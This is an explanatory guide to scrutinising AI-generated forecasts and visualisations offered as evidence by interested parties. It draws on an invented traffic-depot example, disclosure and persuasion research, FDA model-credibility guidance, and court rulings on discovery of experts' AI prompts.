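# Checking AI-generated forecasts and visualisations offered as evidence by an interested party

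## What the sponsor shows and where its interest can enter

Developers, litigants, companies and governments use computer models to support claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as the traffic a new building will bring or the profits a firm would have earned without a rival's misconduct. Planning authorities, regulators and courts have weighed such evidence for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it cheaper to produce, and a forecast now often comes with a realistic video of the predicted result. Whoever commissioned the model usually wants a particular answer, and the recipients have to work out how far that preference has shaped the evidence.

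The *sponsor* is the interested party that offers the result as evidence. A *counterparty* is anyone the sponsor wants to persuade, such as an opposing litigant, a regulator, a resident, a negotiator or a buyer. A *simulation* is a model's computed account of what happened or would happen under stated conditions, including forecasts. A *run* is one execution of a model with fixed inputs and settings. Many models draw random numbers, and the *seed* is the number that fixes those draws so that someone can repeat the run. The *baseline* is the situation or simple rule that the modeller compares a result with. A *specification* is one complete set of choices about data, variables, model and baseline.

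### From traffic counts to a picture

In this invented example, a developer wants to build a delivery depot on the edge of a town. Under the permit limit, the depot may add no more than 15 seconds to the average delay per vehicle at a nearby junction in the evening peak. The developer commissions an AI traffic model, which has learned from past records how queues respond to traffic. The model forecasts an added delay of 9 seconds, and the developer presents this result to the planning authority and a public meeting. An animation shows lorries pulling out of the depot into light traffic.

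To produce that figure, the modeller first needs vehicle counts at the junction and has to choose which days to count. An honest modeller wants ordinary weekdays in term time and will worry if the budget covers only one week, but an interested one could count during the school holidays, when traffic is usually lighter. The estimate of how many lorries the depot will send out has to come from depots already in operation, and an interested modeller could lower it by choosing quieter ones.

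The sponsor's interest can also enter through the model. Some drivers will avoid a slow junction, and a model that lets them do so will show less delay there and more on the side streets, which the permit condition does not cover. Rerouting is realistic, though, and a modeller who left it out would also deserve criticism. This difficulty is common, because the choice that suits a sponsor is often also defensible.

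The modeller's choice of settings can also favour the sponsor. Suppose a proposed depot adds 27 seconds of delay between five and six o'clock and none in the hour before or after. If traffic is equal in all three hours, a modeller who defines the evening peak as four to seven gets an average added delay of 9 seconds. The choice of baseline can have a similar effect. Each extra vehicle adds more delay as a junction fills up, so a modeller who leaves out a housing estate already under construction will make the depot's contribution look smaller.

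Each run draws its own random pattern of arriving vehicles, so the delay differs from seed to seed. Suppose the delays are normally distributed around 16 seconds, just over the limit, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. A modeller who runs the model seven times and reports the average will get something near 16. One who reports only the lowest of the seven will, on average, report about 9. Nothing in that run is false, and anyone who repeats it with the same seed will get the same figure. The same thing happens when a sponsor selects among model specifications, and AI agents have increased the number a sponsor can try by writing and running new analyses at little expense.

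The sponsor's interest can enter last through the picture. Someone chooses which minute of the peak to animate, where to put the camera and, on a coloured map, where green changes to amber. If amber starts at 20 seconds, a junction that fails the permit condition is shown in green.

The sponsor's interest can influence the result at all these points without anyone meaning to deceive. A modeller whose first result is 19 seconds looks for a mistake in the inputs, and may well find one, but has less reason to look if the first result is 9 seconds.

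### What kind of simulation it is

The ways a result can go wrong also depend on the tool that produced it. A physical simulation uses equations for how things move and interact, such as vehicles that brake and accelerate or smoke that rises and cools. It goes wrong when the equations leave something out, or when a quantity such as the gap between cars has the wrong value. The modeller has to write these equations and values down somewhere, so an expert can dispute them one at a time.

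In a machine-learned forecast, an algorithm fits patterns in past records and extends them. The forecast may be accurate for junctions like those in the records but badly wrong for a junction beside a depot if the records include no such junctions. It can also appear more accurate than it is because of *leakage*, which is information in the training or test data that the model could not have had when making a real forecast.

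A language model produces text, so if the sponsor asks one for the delay at the junction, it will usually return a number whether or not it has calculated one, and the number may change with the wording of the question. If the question is about a past event, the outcome may have been in the model's training text. The sponsor can also have a language model do the whole analysis by writing and running code. The model then makes the choices a human modeller would otherwise make, and may choose differently on the next attempt.

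An image model produces a scene that looks plausible for a description, so a prompt for light traffic produces an image of light traffic. The image contains no forecast, and the width of its road and the size of its lorries may not match the plans.

Sponsors often combine these tools. In the depot case, a learned model produced the queue forecast, but a language model may have drafted the report and an image generator may have embellished the animation. If the planning authority checks only the forecast, it learns nothing about the report or the animation.

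### What silence can reveal

The 9-second figure is worth considering even though the developer paid for it. The developer knows its planned shifts and fleet size better than anyone else, and the authority has some leverage because the developer wants to be believed. Economists study this situation as a persuasion game, in which a sender can withhold verifiable information but cannot fake it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) introduces the subject with a furnace salesman whose chart projects a lower lifetime cost for one furnace than for some competing ones.

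Suppose the developer has a full set of runs whose average anyone can verify, and may either publish that average or say nothing. The authority knows this, and knows that the developer wants a low figure. If the developer says nothing, the authority might start by assuming the figure for a typical depot, say 12 seconds. But a developer with 8 or 10 seconds would have published, so the authority raises its estimate, perhaps to 14. A developer with 13 seconds now also does better by publishing, so the authority raises its estimate for silent developers again. This continues until the authority assumes the worst possible figure for any silent developer, and every developer with a better figure has published it.

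Milgrom and Roberts (1985, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1986) show in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a single interested party may be enough if the decision maker thinks strategically and knows both which variables matter and what the interested parties want. If the decision maker lacks that knowledge or sophistication, adding a rival party does not generally solve the problem. A resident who has never heard of rerouting cannot notice that the developer has left out the side streets, and a rival developer with its own depot will not necessarily mention them. Competition helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side then gains by revealing what the other leaves out, and the decision maker needs less knowledge and strategic skill.

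An authority should be more suspicious when the sponsor probably has more evidence to choose from. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) defines what it means for one receiver to expect the sender to have more evidence than another receiver does, and proves that the first receiver responds less favourably to every message. An authority that knows the developer's software can simulate a junction hundreds of times overnight should therefore be less persuaded by one favourable run than an authority that believes the developer did a single laborious calculation.

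Real receivers are often too trusting when a sender withholds information. In a simple laboratory game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favourable information and kept back the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing, at least without repeated feedback, which residents facing their first depot do not get. In another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one, because they expected a receiver who saw only one to suspect the other. Receivers did not become more suspicious. The depot's seven runs most resemble the experiment in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), where senders picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool. Behaviour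 there followed the main qualitative predictions of the theory, so a counterparty has good reason to ask how large the pool was.

### Choosing the explanation after seeing the data

A sponsor can also mislead without withholding anything. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) consider a persuader and a receiver who see the same data, where the persuader supplies only the interpretation. They use "model" to mean any account of how likely the data would be in each possible state of the world, not just a computer program. The receiver starts with a default model and adopts the persuader's if it makes the data at least as likely, given the receiver's prior beliefs.

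Their example is an investor, Pat, who thinks there is a 20% chance that a managed fund is good and will invest only if that rises to 50%. The fund had high returns last year. By Pat's own estimate, a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns and a bad fund 25%, so the overall chance of high returns was 35% (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25). Seeing them raises his belief that the fund is good to 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%, which is not enough for him to invest.

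A broker who earns a commission can offer Pat other readings of the high returns. For each reading, the table shows its *fit*, meaning how likely the high returns would be if that reading were true, and the belief Pat would hold if he accepted it.

| Reading of last year's high returns | Chance of high returns, good fund | Chance of high returns, bad fund | Fit | Pat's belief that the fund is good |
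|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat's own | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| Only good funds do this | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| The broker's best offer | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |
| Any fund would have done this | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The broker can't persuade Pat that only good funds have high returns. Good funds are rare, so high returns would be rare too, and Pat's own account explains them better. The broker has to concede that bad funds sometimes do well, just often enough to match the 35% fit of Pat's account. Pat's belief that the fund is good still rises from 20% to 57%, and Pat invests. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general limit on the fit of any model that produces a given change in beliefs. The limit is one divided by the largest factor by which the probability of any state of the world grows. Here that factor is about 2.86, so the limit is 35%.

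A rival who gains if Pat stays out can counter the broker's 57% with a reading that lowers Pat's belief that the fund is good to 10%. This raises the chance that the fund is bad only from 80% to 90%, so the rival's reading can have a fit of 89%, and Pat adopts it. The broker can answer with a reading that leaves Pat at 22%, with a fit of 91%. Each can improve the fit only by moving Pat's belief less, so the contest ends only at the last row of the table, where the returns were bound to be high and so are no evidence about the fund. Pat is then back at 20%, although the returns were informative under his own reading. A planning authority can likewise return to its initial belief after two consultants have explained away the traffic counts.

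Under this theory, honest experts can be at a disadvantage, because the true account may fit the data worse than a false one. In another example from the same paper, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who assumes a constant chance of success, and starts with no view of what it is, puts the sixth company's chance at 57%. A persuader who says that things changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, gets 80%. Even if the chance really is constant, the persuader's story makes the record about five times as likely (8.3% against 1.7%), because the persuader placed the break after seeing where the failures were. A developer who says that counts from before the bypass opened no longer apply is making the same kind of argument. The argument is sometimes correct, and it is worth checking whether the developer chose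 the cut-off before or after seeing the counts.

More data restrains a persuader if it has only one reasonable interpretation, but if it is open to many, the persuader can choose the one that suits them. Presenting to each investor privately also helps the persuader. Another investor, Oscar, starts at 40% and thinks returns reveal nothing about quality. The broker can persuade Pat and Oscar separately, with different stories, but any story that persuades Oscar leaves Pat at 38% or lower. Counterparties who compare what the sponsor told each of them may find that the versions conflict.

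These results assume fairly trusting receivers, who don't come up with their own explanations or allow for the persuader's freedom to choose one after the fact. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that the main conclusions still hold qualitatively if receivers hold biased persuaders to a stricter standard of fit.

A sponsor may choose both which facts to show and how to explain them. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) models a sender who decides which variables to reveal and proposes a causal story linking them. The receiver sees accurate data on every revealed variable and accepts a story only if the data rule out the alternatives, but can still be misled. In the paper's illustration, an MBA has no effect on earnings, and ability and social skills cause both. A business school tells an employee about one more variable, job tenure. Tenure and having an MBA are unrelated overall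 but related among people with the same earnings. The only causal story about these three variables that fits this pattern is that tenure and the MBA both raise earnings, so the employee believes that the degree does. An employer who wants to correct this belief can reveal the role of ability, but that isn't enough, because people of equal ability who hold MBAs still earn more, owing to their social skills. The employer has to reveal every common cause of MBAs and earnings.

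A depot developer may need only one well-chosen extra variable to support a claim that its new signals will shorten queues, but a claim that depots do not cause congestion is harder to support.

### How people choose between competing explanations

Experiments support much of this. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) showed investors ten years of a company's successes and failures and told them that its chief executive had changed once, altering the chance of success. Advisers then proposed a date for the change and a chance of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor became optimistic, others if the investor became pessimistic. Advisers moved the date to make a biased forecast fit the record, and investors who had to choose between an adviser's account and the true one chose the adviser's 49% of the time. Advisers swayed investors even when they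 had no more information than the investors did. None of three interventions brought the average investor closer to the truth. However, advisers made less biased claims when they faced a rival account that fitted the record well.

One reason is that many people pick one explanation instead of weighing several. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, showed participants two models, one of which had produced the evidence, along with the correct prediction from each. Participants relied entirely on the better-fitting model in a third of answers, and combined the two in the proportions probability theory requires in only 8%. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) reports that a stake in one outcome distorts which model people adopt, and that the effect is larger for those who choose the best-fitting model than for those who weigh the models. A council that badly wants the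 depot's jobs has such a stake.

Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, report more encouraging results. They had 414 people in a Zurich laboratory choose repeatedly between two advisers with conflicting causal accounts of an investment, and let them open any of 18 charts of the underlying data. About three fifths consistently rejected accounts that the data contradicted, without being taught how. They mostly worked out which variables should move together if an account were true, then opened a few relevant charts (the median was four) to check. Those who could not tell which adviser was wrong tended to guard against the worst outcome. Tripling the payments made no difference.

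Much of the contrast with the Barron and Fries investors probably comes from the charts, which showed the true relationships without sampling noise. A wrong account visibly contradicted the charts, whereas ten years of hits and misses can fit many accounts. Traffic counts from a single week are closer to the record of hits and misses. Ambuehl and Thysen's participants also had to stay in the laboratory for at least 75 minutes. In the online pilots, where nothing kept people at the task, more than 80% never opened a chart.

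## Stating the claim and deciding how deeply to check it

A counterparty can test a simulation much as Ambuehl and Thysen's more successful participants tested advice, but it first needs a claim that could be shown to be false. "The depot will have little effect on traffic" is too vague for any measurement to contradict. "The depot adds 9 seconds" is better, but the developer could still argue afterwards about which hours, days and vehicles the claim covered.

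### Writing a sentence that could be false

For the invented depot, a short version of the claim is that *average added evening-peak delay in the opening year will stay under 15 seconds*. It uses the permit limit instead of the forecast figure because the authority's decision changes at 15 seconds. If the true figure turned out to be 13, the forecast would be wrong but the permit would still be justified.

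The authority then has to pin down the details, or the developer can reinterpret the claim later.

| Element | Wording for the depot | What the developer could otherwise argue later |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Added delay per vehicle, averaged over all vehicles entering the junction | The figure covered only cars |
| Place | Every approach to the junction | The side road doesn't count |
| Period | Term-time weekdays, 5 to 6 pm, in the first year | The peak runs from 4 to 7 pm |
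| Conditions | Lorry numbers from the developer's own operating plan, with the new housing estate occupied | The depot turned out busier than the one in the model |
| Uncertainty | At least a 90% chance of staying within the limit | 9 seconds was only a best guess |
| Decision threshold | 15 seconds | 17 is close enough |

Whether a forecast is safe or risky depends on its uncertainty. If the model's errors are normally distributed around zero, a forecast of 9 seconds leaves about a 7% chance of exceeding 15 seconds when the standard deviation is 4 seconds, and about a 23% chance when it is 8 seconds. A single bad year can't disprove a claim of 90%, so testing that part of the claim requires comparing many past forecasts with what happened.

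Added delay also can't be measured directly, because once the depot opens, nobody can observe the queues that would have formed without it. The authority should therefore ask for the forecast total delay both without the depot and with it, say 31 and 40 seconds, since the second figure can be checked by timing the queues. If drivers then wait 52 seconds, the developer may blame general traffic growth. The parties can agree in advance how to settle that, for example by rerunning the model with the traffic that actually arrived.

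A picture also needs to be turned into a written claim. The depot animation shows lorries pulling out into light traffic, which might be stated as "at 5.30 pm on a typical weekday, no more than four vehicles are queuing on the eastern approach". The authority can write that sentence and ask the developer to confirm it. If the developer won't, the authority should give the animation no weight as a forecast. If the developer changes the wording, the change is worth attention, especially if "typical weekday" becomes "typical day".

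### How regulators set the depth of a check

Few counterparties can check everything. Regulators who receive simulations from companies focus their checks where relying on a wrong model would do the most harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this approach for medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance builds on a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40. Under V&V 40, a model has to be more credible when a decision relies on it more heavily or when a wrong decision would have worse consequences.

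A company starts with the *question of interest*, which the model will help to answer. Pras Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, presented the guidance at a 2024 FDA webinar of the same title. He said the question should be about the real world, not the model, and as precise as possible. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. For a metal implant, a better question is whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads anyone expects. The depot sentence is specific in the same way.

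The company then states the *context of use*, the model's role and scope in answering the question. This covers what the model represents, where its key inputs come from, how people will use its output, and what other evidence they will have. For the depot, it might read: "A model trained on past queue records forecasts added delay from one week of traffic counts and the developer's estimate of lorry numbers. The authority has no other forecast." If the developer used the same model only to choose between two layouts for its staff car park, the context of use would differ, and the authority might not need to check the model at all.

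*Model risk* is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision that does harm. It combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much weight the output carries compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is the severity and probability of the harm from a wrong answer to the question. The model's quality affects neither rating, so an excellent model can be high-risk.

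The risk rating determines how rigorous the tests should be. In Pathmanathan's example, a company compares its model with physical samples and can test one, several, or enough for statistical analysis. A medium rating could justify testing several. For the depot, the equivalent choice is how many existing depots to compare with the model's forecasts.

The device guidance leaves out stand-alone machine learning. The FDA's proposal for AI in drug submissions, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), has seven steps. The company defines the question, defines the context of use and assesses the model risk. It then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, and reports the results along with any departures from the plan. The last step is to decide whether the model is adequate for that context of use. The FDA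 strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early. Early discussion makes it harder for a company to choose its tests after seeing which ones the model passes.

The seven-step document was still a draft in 2026, more than a year after comments closed in April 2025, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have raised doubts about how fast the agency's AI plans will move. The device guidance has been final since November 2023. The 2018 edition of V&V 40 is still current, though the standard is now called VVUQ 40, and ASME (2026) lists a new companion report that applies it to part of a knee implant.

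The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), issued in June, is the newest final text. Regulators and drug companies developed it through an international council. It covers machine learning among other methods and uses much the same ratings, but adds one for *model impact*, which measures how far the approach departs from what the regulator would normally expect. A learned traffic model would rate high on this if the authority usually receives conventional junction models. Readers may also find these documents by searching for "super intelligence", which FDA (2026) says federal agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

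All the FDA documents are recommendations, and none deals with traffic. A planning authority can still borrow the method.

### Three cases on the grid

In one of the two hypothetical cases in the FDA's AI draft, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could then go home. Nothing else would inform that choice, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because someone sent home might have the reaction without proper treatment nearby.

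Drug B comes in multi-dose vials, and an AI system checks images of every vial for the correct volume. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. However, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of each batch, so the model's influence is low. The FDA rates the overall risk as medium.

For the depot, the forecast's influence is high because the authority has no other forecast of the delay. If the true delay is 20 seconds, drivers and bus passengers will lose time every weekday, but the authority may be able to retime the signals or limit lorry departures. That suggests a medium consequence, or a high one if ambulances depend on the junction.

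| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium to high: *the depot* | High: *Drug A* |
| **Medium influence** | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low to medium | Medium: *Drug B* |

Two of these ratings come from the FDA's two cases. The others are one reasonable way to apply the FDA's rule that risk increases with either factor. Asked at the webinar about risks that fall between two levels, Pathmanathan said the default was to choose the more rigorous level of testing, though a company may argue for less. The depot therefore starts with the fuller set of checks.

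The model for Drug A deserves every available check: inspecting the data and code, rerunning the analysis independently, testing the model on patients whose data were not used to build it, trying other reasonable specifications and bringing in outside reviewers. The most important number is how often the model labels a high-risk patient low-risk. For Drug B, the manufacturer can compare the image readings with the volumes it already measures. As long as it keeps sampling every batch, there is little reason to rebuild the model.

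The depot authority should get the traffic counts and the basis for the lorry estimate, have someone run the model with many random seeds, and compare its past forecasts with measured delays at existing depots. It should also check how much the 9-second figure changes under other reasonable choices about rerouting, peak hours and the baseline. The animation needs checking too, because residents saw it at the public meeting. One independent traffic engineer could probably review all this without building a second model.

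### Who fills in the grid

A sponsor that rates its own model can argue for a low-risk rating. The depot developer could describe the forecast as one input among several and the harm as a few seconds' wait. Under M15, the drug developer fills in the ratings table itself, though it must justify every rating. At the webinar, FDA science adviser Brent Craven said that justifying how much assessment is enough is "somewhat subjective sometimes".

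If a model is not credible enough for its risk, the AI draft also allows the company to reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. This is reasonable when the evidence is independent of the model, like the measured vials of Drug B. But if the depot developer added a noise study and an air-quality study that both used the traffic model's lorry numbers, the authority would still depend on that one estimate.

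FDA reviewers can challenge a company's rating, but a town's planning committee may have nobody with the expertise to do so. The counterparty should therefore fill in the grid itself, preferably before it sees the sponsor's version. It can rate the consequence without access to the model, because the consequence depends only on the question. To rate the influence, it can ask whether it would still grant the permit without the forecast. If it wouldn't, the influence is high, however many other reports the developer has supplied.

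Counterparties can abuse the grid too. A resident who opposes the depot could rate everything high and use the resulting checks to delay it, and refusing a harmless depot is also a wrong decision. The process is fairer if both sides submit ratings with reasons and the authority resolves the differences. In litigation the two sides may never agree, and a court will apply its own standards for admitting evidence.

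The grid also leaves out the sponsor's motive and its opportunities to select results. Two developers with identical depots and models would get the same rating, even if one ran the model twice and the other ran it two hundred times. Rappoport's result about senders with more evidence to choose from is a reason to check more deeply when the model is easy to rerun and the sponsor won't say how many runs it made.

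### First checks that need no access

Some checks need only the sponsor's published report and a calculator, so they are worth doing even for a low-risk model. They can expose contradictions and missing information, but they can't show that a forecast is accurate, because a language model can write a report with consistent figures even if no forecasting model was ever run.

Checking the units often means converting one figure into another. Suppose the depot report gives the added delay as 9 seconds per vehicle in its summary and as 2 vehicle-hours over the peak hour in an appendix. If 2,400 vehicles use the junction in that hour, 9 seconds each comes to 6 vehicle-hours, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two cover different vehicles. The average also doesn't show how the delay is distributed. If all 6 vehicle-hours fall on 300 vehicles from one side road, each of them waits an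 extra 72 seconds.

Totals should match wherever they appear. Suppose the developer's leaflet about new jobs lists 240 lorry departures between four and seven each evening, about 80 an hour, but the traffic report is based on 40 an hour. The developer may have a good explanation, such as a second exit that avoids the junction, and should be able to give it.

Physical limits show whether the difference matters. If vehicles cross the stop line two seconds apart, a lane whose light is green half the time can pass 900 an hour. If 860 vehicles an hour already use the lane, 40 lorries fill it exactly. With 80 lorries, the total is 940 and 40 vehicles are still queuing at the end of the hour. The last driver to arrive waits about 160 seconds, and the average driver in the lane about 80. Averaged over all 2,400 vehicles at the junction, this delay is roughly 31 seconds each, twice the permit limit.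 The calculation is crude, but a forecast of 9 seconds now needs explaining. The model may have sent some drivers down the side streets. Sales forecasts have similar ceilings, such as the number of households in the area.

A forecast with no uncertainty range is incomplete. The FDA's AI draft calls for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, and under M15, simulations should account for uncertainty in both parameters and assumptions. A range can also be too narrow. If the developer gets "7 to 11 seconds" by running one model with different random seeds, the range reflects the random arrival of vehicles but not the possibility that the lorry estimate is half what it should be.

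If the claim also omits the baseline, the authority has to ask what the 9 seconds are added to. If the developer compares today's traffic with traffic in the opening year, the difference includes the effects of the housing estate and everything else that changes in between. If it compares the plan with a larger depot it once had permission to build, almost any plan will look good.

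## Getting the data, code, settings and prompts

Checking the arithmetic can show that the depot developer's figures contradict each other, but not which of them is right. The planning authority needs the files behind the report to find that out. It should ask for them early and in writing, and the first letter should ask the developer and its consultants not to delete anything. Some of the most revealing records, such as chatbot conversations, disappear unless someone saves them.

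### What to ask for

The table applies a general request list to the invented depot.

| Item | What to ask the developer for | What the authority can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The junction counts exactly as the counter recorded them | See which days the modeller had to choose from |
| Cleaned data | The file that went into the model | Compare it with the raw counts |
| Exclusions | Every day, vehicle or comparison depot the modeller left out, with the reason | Put them back and see whether the forecast moves |
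| Code | Every script, from loading the counts to drawing the charts | Find steps that the report doesn't mention |
| Model name and version | The exact identifier and the dates of use | Get hold of the same model, or learn that nobody can |
| Settings and seeds | The peak hours, the rerouting rule and the seed of each run | Repeat the 9-second run |
| Every run | A log that includes failed and abandoned runs | See whether 9 seconds is typical |
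| Prompts and chat logs | Whole conversations with any AI tool, including its answers | See what the modeller asked the tool to show |
| Client's instructions | The brief, the contract and messages about the results | Learn who supplied the assumptions |
| Earlier drafts | Every version that went to the developer | Find out when the figure changed, and why |

The raw and cleaned data are most useful together. Suppose the cleaned file covers four weekdays, with an average of 2,400 vehicles in the peak hour, and the raw file has a fifth day with 2,650, which the modeller dropped, citing a "counter fault". Counters do fail, and the minute-by-minute record may show when this one did. If the record shows nothing unusual, the fifth day should be included, which raises the average to 2,450. At a busy junction, that 2% increase in traffic would raise delay by more than 2%.

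With a machine-learned model, the code isn't enough. The numbers the model learned, its *weights*, are stored in a separate file, and two models with identical code can give different forecasts if their weights differ. The authority therefore needs the trained model itself, or at least a way to run it on inputs the authority chooses.

The log of runs matters because a party can easily get a favourable result by running the model many times. In the earlier case, the delay varies between seeds, with an average of 16 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. The chance of getting at least one result of 9 seconds or less is about 8% with one run, 45% with seven and 92% with thirty. The authority can't interpret the 9-second run until it knows how many others there were.

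A sponsor can understate the number of runs, but output files carry dates and a cloud provider's bill lists the hours of computing. If the bill covers 200 hours and the runs in the log would have taken ten, the developer should explain the other 190. Litigators already ask this kind of question. In *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, Cox (2026) discusses a copyright dispute and warns company lawyers that a witness who calls the prompts simple will face questions about the unsuccessful ones, the number of tries and the results left out.

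Chat logs should come as an export from the account, since a sponsor who pastes conversations into a document can omit some of them. The request should also cover the AI's answers and any work an AI agent did by itself, because an agent may try several analyses for a single prompt.

Earlier drafts need careful reading. If the first draft gave a figure of 19 seconds and the final report gives 9, the authority can ask what mistake the modeller corrected and whether they kept looking for others after the figure fell.

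The whole list is appropriate for the depot, which rated medium to high on the risk grid. For a model used only to help lay out the staff car park, the raw counts and a description of the method would be enough.

### The Watson Grinding logs

A 2026 trial in Houston showed how much chat logs can reveal beyond what is in a finished report. In January 2020, propylene leaked from a hose at the Watson Grinding factory and exploded, killing three people and destroying about 200 homes. Survivors sued the manufacturer 3M, whose technician had worked on the factory's gas detectors. 3M blamed Watson Grinding's negligence and hired Josh Autenrieth, an engineer at Knighthawk Engineering, to write an independent report. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), he charged $475 an hour, $90,000 in all, and the report was 30 pages long.

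The logs came to light because a lawyer for the survivors noticed that an exhibit read as if AI had written it. The exhibit was a five-page "citation overlay" comparing Autenrieth's report with another expert's. The lawyers demanded the prompts, and Autenrieth's deposition (sworn questioning before trial) stopped for three hours while he gathered 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, published the central prompts. Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". According to Swift (2026), in *AI prompts in discovery*, Autenrieth made the request on 10 June and the first draft followed 17 minutes later. The draft opened by neutrally describing Autenrieth's task as evaluating whether 3M's technician had met the standard of care. It left legal fault to the court,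 then put 3M's "technical causative responsibility" at 0%.

Large parts of the report Autenrieth submitted were identical to ChatGPT's text. The survivors' lawyers attributed more than 80% of the report to ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, and other accounts give figures of up to 90%.

Someone who read only the 30 pages would have seen an engineer weigh the facts and clear his client. The logs showed that the request had specified the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, since 3M's technician might have done the job properly. But a tool instructed to find 0% will probably produce an argument for 0% whatever the technician did, so a jury can't learn anything about the technician from that argument.

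The survivors' lawyers called Autenrieth as their own witness. He admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but stood by his credentials, according to *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* (Irish Legal News). The jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and found 3M 30% responsible, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the survivors' law firm, Arnold & Itkin. 3M is appealing. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the logs mattered, because the jurors also had to judge the work on the gas detectors.

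The lawyers were lucky that the exhibit looked the way it did, because a more careful expert would have edited it. A counterparty who routinely asks every sponsor for chat logs doesn't depend on such luck. Swift expects the logs to become less revealing. People will keep awkward requests off company accounts, or ask a chatbot for five framings and pick one, which leaves no record of what they wanted. The log would still contain the four rejected framings, which is another reason to ask for the answers as well as the prompts.

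### Expert disclosure in US federal courts

The Houston trial took place in a Texas state court. In federal civil cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what each side must disclose. A party that hires an expert to testify must hand over a signed report without being asked. The report must contain all the expert's opinions with "the basis and reasons for them", the facts or data the expert considered, and any exhibits. It must also list the expert's qualifications, recent testimony and pay.

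Other items on the request list are harder to get. Since 2010 the rule has protected drafts of the report and most messages between the expert and the client's lawyers. The exceptions are messages about the expert's pay, about facts or data the lawyers supplied and the expert considered, and about assumptions the lawyers supplied and the expert relied on. If the depot dispute reached a federal court, the authority could probably learn that the developer's lawyer had told the modeller to assume 40 lorries an hour, but it probably couldn't get the draft with the 19-second figure.

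Prompts don't fit neatly into either group. A prompt can resemble a private note, an early draft or a step in the analysis, and a federal court in Connecticut has now had to choose. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell companies in 2021 over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert was Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, who testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the documents in the case, and the model returned lists of document numbers.

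Shell asked for the prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) sets out CLF's three objections, all of which Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected on 18 May 2026:

- CLF argued that prompts were outside the scope of discovery. Farrish replied that an expert's method is open to discovery, and that narrowing down the documents was part of Oreskes's method.
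- CLF also relied on an agreement between the parties that protected "expert notes". Farrish held that such an agreement "must be quite clear" before it can block relevant discovery, and this one didn't clearly cover prompts.
- CLF's last argument was that Oreskes had used only search terms, which Shell already had. A party's good-faith statement that nothing more exists normally settles the matter. Here, though, Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in an earlier declaration, which gave Shell a reason for doubt.

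Counterparties outside court can use Shell's method when a sponsor denies having any prompts, since the sponsor may have described its "prompting strategy" in a press release or a methods appendix.

CLF objected to the May order, but District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld it in full in November 2026 (*Conservation Law Foundation, Inc. v. Equilon Enterprises LLC*, No. 3:21-cv-933, docket entry 1032, District of Connecticut). Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2 December 2026) explains that Oliver also held that when an expert's team uses prompts to help choose her documents, those prompts are part of "the basis" of her opinions.

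Prompts belong in the original disclosure if they are part of the basis for the expert's opinion, but if they are only part of the method, the other side has to know about them and ask. A party that leaves out required information can lose the right to use it at trial, unless the omission was harmless or had a good justification.

Prompts used to select documents can shape an opinion as much as prompts used to write it. Someone could ask a model for every document about flood risk, or only for those in which managers ignored it. An honest historian could read each set with equal care and form different views of the company. Similarly, a depot modeller who takes lorry numbers only from quiet depots will produce a skewed forecast.

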